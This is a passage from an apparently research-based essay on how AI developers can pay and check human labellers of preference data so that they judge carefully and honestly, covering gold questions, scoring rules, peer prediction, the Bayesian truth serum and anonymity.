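How well the check works depends mainly on δ, and the few available measurements of it differ widely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, although different people agreed only modestly about overall similarity. A check that compares people with themselves should do well in that situation, but one point is a large margin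 on a five-point scale.

Preferences may be less stable than similarity ratings. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of the repeated comparisons. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal.

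Putting 68 per cent into the formula gives an effort level of 0.4 if δ is 0.1, but the same 68 per cent could equally come from full effort and a δ of 0.64. The check measures only the product η(1 − δ), so a company that assumed the wrong δ could accuse careful people of ignoring more than half of their items. If δ is 0.64, the company needs about 1,900 repeated items to distinguish an effort level of 0.8 from full effort.

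Some items also give people no basis for a consistent rating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The person may have been inattentive, but it's also unclear how a careful person would rate a greeting.

### Turning the score into pay

Once a company has a score, it can offer a contract based on it. In the simplest one, the contributor receives base pay, plus a bonus if they pass at least a threshold number of checks. They know the terms and choose the effort level that maximises

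value of base pay + P(pass | η) × value of the bonus − cost of effort at η

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this with an ideal case in which the company can see effort directly and pays for the amount it wants. The company's loss is how much worse off it is than in that case.

Suppose the bonus is $100, δ is 0.1, and the threshold is 86 per cent agreement on repeated items, the rate expected at an effort level of 0.8. Judging each percentage point of items properly takes effort that the contributor values at 50 cents. Their best choice of effort level depends on how many items the company repeats.

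| Repeated items | Effort level the contributor chooses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 |

With only 100 repeats, a contributor has to stay well above the threshold to allow for bad luck. More repeats make the score more accurate, so the contributor can stay closer to the threshold and put in less effort. The company can restore that effort by raising the threshold, but contributors will still settle only a little above the new one.

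Because contributors stay so close to the threshold, some miss the bonus by chance. Most people dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. At the effort level a contributor chooses, the chance of landing exactly on the threshold is proportional to 1/n, where n is now the number of checks. Scores slightly below the threshold are almost as likely, and the number of them likely enough to matter grows as √(n/log n). Multiplying the two shows that the chance of missing the bonus, and therefore the company's loss, shrinks as 1/√(n log n).

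The company can do better with linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of checks passed. There is no threshold to settle near, so an extra bit of attention always earns the same amount. Luck still affects pay, but its variance shrinks as 1/n, and so does the company's loss. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 cuts the loss to a tenth under linear pay, but only to about a quarter with a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. (If contributors could choose only from a few fixed effort levels, the loss from a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink exponentially, because nobody could save just a little effort.)

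In one simulation, the loss under linear pay was about 0.0123/n, where n is the number of checks. With 100 checks, the loss is roughly 0.04 per cent of the company's ideal payoff, so the choice of contract may matter less than what the checks measure. In the example above, an extra percentage point of attention takes 50 cents of effort and raises agreement by 0.45 points, so under linear pay the company has to offer about $1.11 per point of agreement. With 100 repeats, luck would typically move a careful contributor's pay by about $2.40. If δ were 0.64, the company would have to offer $2.78 per point, and luck would move pay by about $13.

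The loss also depends on how much contributors mind risk. If they don't mind it at all, linear pay achieves the ideal result even with a single check. *Double or Nothing* (2014) considers this indifference to risk a reasonable assumption for crowd workers, who do tens to hundreds of tasks a day and whose hourly earnings quickly settle near the average. It seems less reasonable for a lawyer whose weekly bonus depends on one test.

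### An experiment on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried hidden checks on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged which reply was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Everyone received base pay, plus a 50% bonus if they got both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like any other comparison. For the other 45, an added sentence in each gold question told them which reply to select, as attention checks in surveys often do. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could use them to measure accuracy.

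| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The realistic questions separated accurate from inaccurate contributors better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7. But on a seven-question test, the extra 4 points are less than a third of a question per person, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

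The instructed questions may also have penalised some careful people. In one, a user asked how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media. The added sentence told participants to select the reply that explained how, but the general instructions told them to pick the safer one. Someone who read both replies and followed the general instructions would have failed the question.

Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the realistic questions influenced behaviour more. The experiment can't show that, because it compares people who passed with people who failed, and careful people would probably have done better on both the gold questions and the rest anyway. It also can't show that the bonus raised effort, since everyone was offered one. Two gold questions are also a weak test, because someone who attends to half the items would pass 56 per cent of the time.

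Hettiachchi and colleagues compared bonuses with other methods of improving quality, on a task with right answers. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in photographs, some of which had as many as 14 faces. They tested five methods: paying more for photographs with more faces, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting up the work, having workers improve earlier workers' boxes, and using openly marked gold questions with feedback on workers' accuracy. Only the gold questions with feedback improved quality. Adding warnings and bonuses tied to the gold questions, and adjusting how often the questions appeared, raised accuracy to 7.5 per cent above that of workers who had no such questions.

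A bonus may work better when contributors can see how they are doing and what to change. Earlier experiments on performance pay found that bonuses help only where more effort improves the work. In preference comparisons, feedback could also teach contributors what the reviewer likes.

### Passing without judging

If careless contributors pick the longer answer instead of flipping coins, the rate at which they agree with themselves becomes

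η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η) = 1 − ηδ/2

Contributors who put in less effort now get higher agreement scores. With δ at 0.1, someone who never reads an answer scores 100 per cent, while a careful contributor scores 95. At $1.11 per point, the person who skips the reading earns about $5.50 more for no effort. Someone who lets a chatbot choose may do nearly as well, because a chatbot will usually give the same answer to the same clear question.

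Gold questions can catch contributors who always pick the longer answer, but only if that answer is sometimes wrong. If it is correct on 70 per cent of the questions, these contributors will score 70 per cent. Balancing the list so that the shorter answer is correct half the time would lower their score to 50 per cent.

A list chosen by a reward model is unlikely to be balanced in this way. A model that favours length will be most certain about pairs in which the better answer is also the longer one, so it will tend to leave out the questions that would expose its bias. Contributors whose labels differ from the model's also lose their bonus, even when they are right. If the company then trains its next reward model on the labels of those who passed, the new model may inherit the old one's bias. A company could guard against this by having experts write gold questions in which the longer or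 more polished answer contains a clear error.

People can also apply the wrong criterion consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one contributor may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeated items won't reveal this difference if each contributor answers them the same way every time.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the majority's opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A company that filtered for consistency might select strict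 people and mistake them for careful ones. It is still unclear whether such filtering improves the trained model.

Asking for a written explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People missed 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and their explanations were about as long as usual. Their original choices may still have been careful, because the page showed only one answer and they couldn't repeat the comparison. But if people can explain a choice they didn't make, a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how someone chose.

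### When contributors recognise the checks

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that if a large batch contains only a few gold questions, workers can identify them together and give them extra attention. Suppose each contributor labels 1,000 items, including 30 gold questions from a pool of 100, and ten contributors compare the items they saw. On average, three of them will have seen each gold question. An ordinary item shown to only three people in a workforce of 1,000 will almost never reach two of the ten, so the items they have in common are probably gold. Each contributor could then answer the 30 gold questions carefully, guess on the other 970 items and get a perfect score. The company can prevent this by retiring gold questions quickly, but it then has to keep finding new ones.

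Repeated items are even easier to beat, since a contributor who saves each prompt and answer can search for the prompt and copy the earlier answer. The company could make the prompt harder to find by rewording it, but this would also make honest contributors look less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7 per cent of cases.

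Data companies can also monitor contributors directly, but this has met resistance. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reports that on 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about tracking and identity checks on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Such monitoring may reveal a rented account or an open chatbot window, but it can't show whether a cardiologist who spent ten minutes on a page was thinking about the answers.

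The dismissals Cox reported show that companies act on what their checks find, but not whether the checks improve the labels. No data company appears to have published figures on how a check or bonus changes accuracy. A company could measure the effect of a bonus by offering it to a random half of a project's contributors and having experts review labels from both halves without knowing which is which. If the experts agreed as often as those in the research-report study, about 2,500 labels from each half would be enough to detect a rise in average effort from 0.8 to 1. Judging contributors one by one would be much more expensive, because it would take about 1,250 labels for each of them.

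## Payments for honesty when there is no answer key

Gold questions show whether a contributor gets clear-cut items right, and repeated items show whether they are consistent. Neither gives contributors a reason to report an unpopular opinion or admit doubt. Economists and computer scientists have designed payments that should give them one, because an honest answer earns the most on average even when the buyer doesn't know which answer is right. The mathematical results hold under their assumptions, but experiments with people have given mixed results.

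### Paying for an honest probability

The easiest case is a claim that someone can check later. Suppose a lawyer reads a chatbot's summary of a court ruling and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is accurate. A law librarian will check it next week. The developer could ask the lawyer for her probability and pay her that fraction of a dollar if the summary is accurate, or one dollar minus that amount if it isn't. She would expect to earn 68 cents on average if she said 80 per cent, but 80 cents if she said 100, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

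A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting their true probability. The quadratic rule is one example. If she states a probability q, it pays

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the summary is accurate
- 1 − q² if it isn't.

Let p be the probability she really believes. Her expected payment is then

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

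Her report, q, appears only in the last term. That term is zero when q equals p and lowers her payment otherwise, so she earns the most by reporting honestly.

The rule also rewards her for reading the ruling. If she doesn't read it and says 50 per cent, she earns 75 cents. If reading it would leave her 95 per cent sure one way or the other, she can expect about 95 cents, so reading is worth about 20 cents for every dollar at stake. But the penalty for small misreports is very small. If she says 70 per cent when she believes 80, she loses one cent on average.

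The rule's effect depends on the later check. If the librarian only gives a second opinion, the rule rewards the lawyer for honestly forecasting that opinion, which may differ from the lawyer's own.

### When explaining the payment backfires

People who dislike risk may report probabilities closer to 50 per cent than they really believe, because the quadratic payment then varies less. Experimenters therefore often use a version called the binarized scoring rule, which turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who says 80 per cent has a 96 per cent chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36 per cent chance if it doesn't. In theory, anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should be honest, however they feel about risk.

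Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters told students the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red, such as two in ten, and then asked them to report that chance, with an $8 prize at stake. The students already had the right answer, so any other report was false. The experimenters told everyone that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they explained. About 60 students saw each version of the instructions. The table shows the percentage of reports that were false.

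| What students saw | All rounds | Chance was 50% | Chance was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| No figures | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |

Explaining the incentive in detail roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Another group began with no figures but learned after each round the chance of winning that their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

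Students who saw the figures tended to move their reports toward 50 per cent. Lowering a report from 80 to 70 per cent reduces the chance of winning from 96 to 91 per cent if the urn is red, and raises it from 36 to 51 per cent if the urn is blue. This can look like a good trade if a student forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. Some students wrote that they had stayed at 50 because it gave them a 75 per cent chance of winning whichever urn came up.

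The task was artificial, since people aren't normally paid to repeat a number. But the pull toward the middle also appeared, less strongly, when students had to work out a probability from new evidence. This pull can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition, and found that men were more overconfident than women only when the figures were hidden from participants. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage honest reports.

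A developer could tell contributors that honesty pays best and offer the formula on request. Only one of the 60 students who saw no figures asked for it. But contributors would have to trust the developer, which may be hard for people whose pay a data company has withheld.

### Using another contributor as the answer key

Most preference comparisons are never checked later. Peer prediction can pay contributors without such a check, based on how their answers relate statistically to other people's. Paying only for agreement doesn't work, as experience on platforms that reward the majority answer has shown, but a small correction to the payment rule can make it reward honesty.

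Suppose raters label chatbot answers "good" or "bad", and 80 per cent of answers look good to any one rater. When an answer looks good to one rater, a second rater also calls it good 85 per cent of the time. When it looks bad to the first rater, the second still calls it good 60 per cent of the time. If the developer pays $1 for agreement, a rater who thinks an answer is bad expects 40 cents for saying so and 60 cents for calling it good.

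The payment rule then subtracts how often the peer gives the same label on other items, which is 80 per cent for "good" and 20 per cent for "bad".

| Rater sees | Rater says | Chance that peer agrees | Peer's usual rate for that label | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 40% | 20% | +$0.20 |
| Bad | Good | 60% | 80% | −$0.20 |
| Good | Good | 85% | 80% | +$0.05 |
| Good | Bad | 15% | 20% | −$0.05 |

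Honesty now pays in both cases. When a rater sees a bad answer, the peer is still less likely to say "bad" than "good", but is twice as likely as usual to say "bad", and the payment rewards that increase. A rater who says "good" to everything earns nothing on average, because the peer agrees with them exactly as often as usual.

Dasgupta and Ghosh turned this idea into a payment rule in 2013, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). The buyer secretly chooses a bonus item that both raters have judged, and pays 1 if they agree on it. The buyer then compares the first rater's label on a second item with the peer's label on a third, and deducts 1 if they match. Matches between unrelated items show how often the two raters would agree by chance. If everyone is honest, they earn more on average than with any other set of strategies,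 except all swapping "good" and "bad", which earns the same. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this result requires that there be only two possible answers and that one rater's answer make the same answer from another rater more likely.

The rewards are small and noisy. In the example, a careful rater averages 8 cents an item with a $1 stake. If the rater values the effort of careful reading at $2 an item, the developer has to raise the stake to at least $25 to make it worthwhile. Each payment is 1, 0 or −1 times the stake, so earnings also depend on luck. After 100 payments, roughly one careful rater in ten would still have a total below zero.

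### More than two possible answers

The correction can fail when raters use a finer scale. Suppose they can call an answer poor, good or excellent, and peers use those labels 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the time. When a rater sees an excellent answer, the chance that a peer says "excellent" rises to 20 per cent, and the chance of "good" rises to 55 per cent. On a $1 stake, a rater who honestly reports "excellent" earns 10 cents on average (20 − 10), while one who reports "good" earns 15 cents (55 − 40).

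Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades on a large online-course platform did not meet the condition that makes the simple rule safe. Their solution is called correlated agreement. For each pair of labels i and j, the buyer works out

Δ(i, j) = P(one rater says i and the other says j) − P(i) × P(j)

A positive value means that the two labels occur together more often than they would by chance. The buyer pays for every such pair, not just for identical labels. In the example, "good" and "excellent" go together, so a rater who sees an excellent answer earns 25 cents for either label, (20 + 55) − (10 + 40), but would lose 25 cents for calling it "poor".

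No set of strategies now pays more than honesty, and honesty always pays more than answering without looking. But the rater has no financial reason to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that honesty is strictly better only if no two labels have the same pattern of positive and negative values. The buyer doesn't need to know the exact probabilities, only which pairs of labels tend to occur together, and can estimate this from the answers if there are many items.

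### A test with Halloween sweets

These guarantees concern what people earn if they work out the rule, and are little help in predicting what people will do. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers imagined collecting sweets from one of two houses. One house gave out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and the rest of the sweets were gummy bears. Each player privately saw one sweet, told a clown it was one kind or the other, and was paid based on everyone's claims. Players in the same game couldn't talk to each other, but they could see earlier claims.

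The experiment used an older form of peer prediction with payment tables, which didn't compare answers across rounds. In the first version, a player whose claim matched another player's earned $1.50 if they had claimed M&M's and $1.20 if they had claimed gummy bears. A mismatch paid much less. If everyone was honest, players would average 91 cents a round, but they could all earn $1.50 a round by always claiming M&M's. At the end, players received their average reward as a bonus.

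| Payment rule | Average if all are honest | Payment if all make the same claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches pay, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Matches pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Four players, matching all three others pays less than switching | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
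| Four players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| Flat pay | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

In the first two versions, players found the most profitable way to make claims that ignored which sweet they had, and only about one game in twenty ended with everyone honest. The next two versions removed the easy profit from making identical claims, but players still didn't become honest. In the third version, more than half the players claimed M&M's about half the time whichever sweet they had, perhaps because they couldn't understand the payment table.

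The flat-pay result calls for caution because those players were alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Telling the truth also took them no effort, since they had already seen the sweet, whereas a contributor has to read two legal memos before having an honest opinion about them. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than playing strategically. The instructions also stressed that players could claim either sweet, whereas a data company is unlikely to tell its contributors that they can give either answer.

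Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does better in theory, because players who all claim M&M's would earn nothing. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which honesty is more stable when it pays more than any alternative, and another experiment in which uninformative answers weren't a problem. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction in online polls could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

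### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004, the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer then scores

log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted score above zero, and those that turn out less common score below it. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

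*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the logic with a question about whether people have exaggerated deductions on a tax return. People who have done it tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. If they realise this, they will expect the average estimate to be too low, and so expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. People who haven't done it will likewise expect "no" to be surprisingly common.

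The method should also help people who know they are in the minority. The paediatrician who preferred the short reply expected 65 per cent of contributors to choose the long one, and answering honestly cost her $5.30 under the platform's majority bonus. If she treats her own preference as evidence, she may expect the average contributor to predict that 70 per cent will choose the long reply. She would then expect to score log(35/30), or about +0.15, for choosing the short reply and log(65/70), or about −0.07, for choosing the long one.

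To test this, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised, without saying that a third were invented. In one experiment, 117 students saw 60 items. Some were paid a flat fee, and others were paid according to their truth-serum score, which they saw after every item. Half of each group also received 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

| Payment | Real items "recognised" | Invented items "recognised" |
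|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 58% | 24% |
| Flat fee plus 25 cents per claim | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum plus 25 cents per claim | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum nearly halved false claims, even when students could earn money by exaggerating. It did not reduce false claims about a few believable inventions, such as a third *Sister Act* film, probably because students sincerely thought they had heard of them. In a smaller test, 27 people who received the payments with no explanation claimed to have heard of fewer invented items as the survey went on. They still claimed to have heard of 19 per cent of the invented items overall.

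Gao, Mao and colleagues recount that Prelec and two colleagues had already tried the method on a more sensitive subject in 2012, when they anonymously surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their use of questionable research practices. Since the researchers couldn't pay anonymous people individually, they told one group that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation to a charity the respondent chose. In that group, 35 per cent admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27 per cent of the others. The group was also more likely to admit to stopping data collection early after getting the desired result, at 22.5 per cent compared with 15.6 per cent.

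Only those two of the ten practices showed a difference clearly larger than chance would explain. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, but so few people admitted it that the rise may be luck. Nobody had an independent record of what the psychologists had done either, so it is an assumption that more admissions mean more honesty.

### Opinions are harder than facts

Later tests on opinions have been less encouraging. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen planned for 700 people on Prolific to rate seven statements about topics such as free will and torture, and published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Answers under the truth serum did not differ significantly from answers under ordinary pay. They also found weak evidence that making predictions alone affected people's answers, which would be a problem for a method that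 requires predictions.

In *Does Truth Pay*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as the claim that some groups are inferior to others. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 with ordinary pay and about 23 with the truth serum. The researchers had expected the truth serum to increase agreement, because they thought people normally hide such views. Paying some of the bonuses halfway through, to build trust, made no difference.

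Neville and Williams consider two possibilities. People who knew that the researchers would score their answers may have tried harder to please them, or the truth serum may have made people think more carefully and reject statements they would otherwise have accepted. The data don't show which is right, because nobody knows what the participants really believed.

The payments also differed. The students in Weaver and Prelec's study could see after each item what their answer had earned. In the two later studies, participants read that an algorithm from MIT would score their truthfulness, and learned only afterwards whether they had won a bonus. A developer therefore has some evidence for using such payments to stop doctors from overstating which drugs they have prescribed, but much less for using them to get doctors' honest preference between two consoling messages.

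### Bonuses and written feedback

Most of the theory assumes that pay rises in proportion to the score, but companies often pay a bonus for scores above some threshold. Suppose honest answers always score 6 points, while a gamble scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Honest answers score higher on average, but if the bonus requires 8 points, a contributor who gambles wins it half the time and an honest one never does.

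Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), motivated partly by feedback for AI training, address this in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* by proposing a stricter standard. Honesty must give contributors the best chance of reaching whatever threshold the company picks. They found that no existing method meets this standard without strong assumptions, so they designed one, called enforced agreement, that meets it when there are two possible answers. Contributors would still need to believe that honesty gives them the best chance.

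Another extension covers written answers, which rarely match word for word. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores one participant's answer by how much it helps a language model predict what another participant will say. The paper uses these scores to evaluate and train language models, and cites earlier work that applied language models to written peer review.

A developer might ask two cardiologists to criticise the same chatbot reply. Suppose a language model puts the chance that the second cardiologist will mention a dangerous drug interaction at 10 per cent before it is given the first cardiologist's comments, and at 30 per cent afterwards. The first cardiologist earns credit for the increase. Generic praise would earn little, because the model would have predicted it anyway. But two contributors who pasted the reply into the same chatbot could also earn credit, because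 their comments would predict each other very well.

### Shared shortcuts and collusion

Peer prediction can pay contributors for any information they have in common, even if it is unrelated to quality. Preference comparisons are especially exposed if the software shuffles the two answers, because A and B then each win half the time and the correction always subtracts one half. Two careful experts who agree on 71 per cent of pairs, like those who compared research reports, each average +0.21, while two people who always pick the longer answer agree every time and average +0.50.

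The developer can fix this case by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B. People who always choose the longer answer then match on unrelated items too, so they earn nothing. But the developer has to know about the shortcut first, and a chatbot's opinion is harder to label than length.

Suppose a chatbot's choice matches any careful contributor's 70 per cent of the time. If everyone else is careful, copying the chatbot earns 0.20 per pair and careful judgment earns 0.21, so the extra work is barely worth doing. If 30 per cent of the others copy the chatbot, copying earns 0.29 and careful judgment still earns 0.21. The payment then encourages more people to copy, and the developer sees agreement rise.

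Shnayder and colleagues cite researchers who noticed the general problem in 2016 and suggested checking a random fraction of answers against the truth. For AI data, this means returning to gold questions, whose answers are already known, and preferably using ones that popular chatbots get wrong.

Contributors can also collude on a shortcut. Suppose three of the five cardiologists on a project always pick the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. If the developer compares each of the three with a randomly chosen colleague, they will agree 75 per cent of the time and earn +0.25, more than they would if all five were honest. In a pool of 1,000 raters, the same three would almost never be matched with each other and would earn close to nothing. Random matching therefore protects large projects much better than it protects small panels of specialists.

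### Contributors with different tastes or a stake in the result

Honest people can lose money if their tastes are unusual. Suppose 80 per cent of contributors always prefer the briefer answer and 20 per cent the more detailed one. With shuffled answers, someone who likes detail agrees with a random colleague only 20 per cent of the time and averages −0.30, but could average +0.30 by reporting the opposite preference. Recording the choices as "brief" and "detailed" would remove the penalty, but nobody would earn anything for answering honestly.

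The truth serum has a similar weakness. If everyone already knows that opinion divides 80 to 20, no answer is more common than predicted, so every answer scores zero. The developer could compare contributors only with others who share their tastes, but it would have to learn those tastes without giving people a reason to misstate them.

All these payments also assume that contributors don't care what the developer does with their answers. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of someone who misrates a restaurant to send it more business. In the good-or-bad example, a rater who calls a bad answer good gives up 40 cents compared with answering honestly. That loss might deter someone with a mild preference, but not a campaigner or a company with a product to promote. Strategyproof ways of combining answers address that motive, but they don't pay anyone to read the answers carefully.

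## Anonymity, fixed pay and real consequences

People often misunderstand payments for honesty, which tie money to each answer. A developer can instead pay people for their time, hide who gave which answer, or put the answers to real use.

### Hourly pay and close contact

OpenAI changed how it managed its labellers after the project in which summarisation models learned to copy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers to judge the kind of quality the researchers cared about, which the earlier labellers apparently hadn't done. They hired people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

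New labellers began with paid training. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labellers stayed on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a Reddit post, they wrote down how they understood each summary of it, because a summary that seems clear to someone who has read the post may be ambiguous to someone who hasn't. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and show them where they disagreed. Labellers could also ask questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

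On one subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the estimate for labellers across the whole training set was also 73 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues had estimated only 38 per cent agreement in the earlier project, but their labellers chose among four summaries, so guessing would have produced 25 per cent agreement rather than 50.

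We can't tell how much the hourly wage contributed, because the team also changed the labellers' training and its contact with them, used much larger models, and collected labels in big batches between training runs. The wage also came with a speed requirement, so labellers still had some reason to hurry.

Agreement with the researchers was a sensible target here, because Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they would judge good themselves. The same target would make less sense for a developer who hires cardiologists for their own opinions. If the developer showed them which answers its engineers preferred and dismissed those who kept disagreeing, high agreement might only mean that the cardiologists had learned the engineers' taste. Even in the summary project, leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Researchers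 agreed about 95 per cent of the time when they discussed comparisons with one another, but that doesn't show that discussion made them right more often.

Labellers had more say in a later project on summarising books, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A second labeller often wrote detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could respond. Labellers have less reason to avoid unusual choices when they can explain them.

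Fixed pay doesn't always remove the reward for speed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* paid a flat fee for each study, based on how long people took in a pilot, so that a typical participant would earn $15 an hour. But someone who finished the $7.50 study in 15 minutes instead of 30 would have earned $30 an hour. A flat fee for a single session therefore rewards speed, as a piece rate does. Paying for time worked avoids this, and workers paid by the minute read the star graphs more carefully than those paid per graph.

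People who use a dataset often can't find out how its labellers were paid. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) looked at 200 papers that applied machine learning, 45 of which involved new human labelling. Thirty-one of those gave no information about compensation. Ten rewarded labellers with authorship, and the other four used volunteers or said they had paid nothing.

### Explaining a judgment to someone

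An hourly wage gives contributors less reason to rush, but it doesn't give them a reason to think hard. They may think harder if they expect to explain themselves, which psychologists call accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that the effect depends on the audience. People tend to move toward the audience's view when they know what it is. When they don't know it and have to explain how they reached their judgment, they tend to think more carefully, because they need to be ready for objections from any side.

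It also matters when people learn that they will have to justify their decisions. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) distinguished both of these reactions from a third, in which people who have already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it. A developer that plans to question contributors should therefore tell them before they start. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always affects decisions, but that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

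Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list several benefits that experiments have found when people answer for their process and not just for the result. These include searching for information more thoroughly and stating probabilities that are closer to how often things happen. But participants in most of these experiments did not know which procedures the evaluator considered good. Employees usually do know, so they may follow the approved procedure even when it is a bad one. Participants may also have received different signals about respect, because those who had to explain their process usually expected an interview about their reasoning, whereas many of those judged on results were just offered a bonus.

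The benefits also seem to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011) found that answering for the process worked better than answering for the result in simple tasks, where each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer. It had no advantage in tasks where people had to consider the clues as a whole, which is probably closer to choosing between two letters of condolence. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people who had to justify randomly selected judgments were less confident about those judgments but no more accurate. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff took part in a simulated meeting, where accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate.

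None of this research was done in AI data collection, where contributors gradually learn from reviewers' marks what the reviewers want. A developer that wanted doctors' own judgment could hide reviewers' preferences from them and tell them at the start that a doctor from another hospital might ask about some of their choices. This would probably work best early in a project, before contributors had told one another which explanations reviewers liked.

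### Answers that nobody can trace

Contributors have less reason to please an audience that can't identify them. A company can easily remove names before other experts see the labels, which should reduce the pressure to impress peers. But the company still knows who submitted what, and it decides who keeps the job. It can promise not to look, but contributors have to believe the promise. Stiennon and colleagues made such a promise when they surveyed their labellers anonymously and told them the answers would not affect hiring or firing.

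Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people even if they don't trust the person asking. Suppose a company wants to know how many contributors let a chatbot choose their answers last week. Asking directly may not work, since most of the people who had revealed their AI use in the Prolific experiment didn't admit it. Instead, each contributor privately rolls a die and responds "true" or "false" to one of two statements:

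- after a 1 or 2, "I let a chatbot choose"
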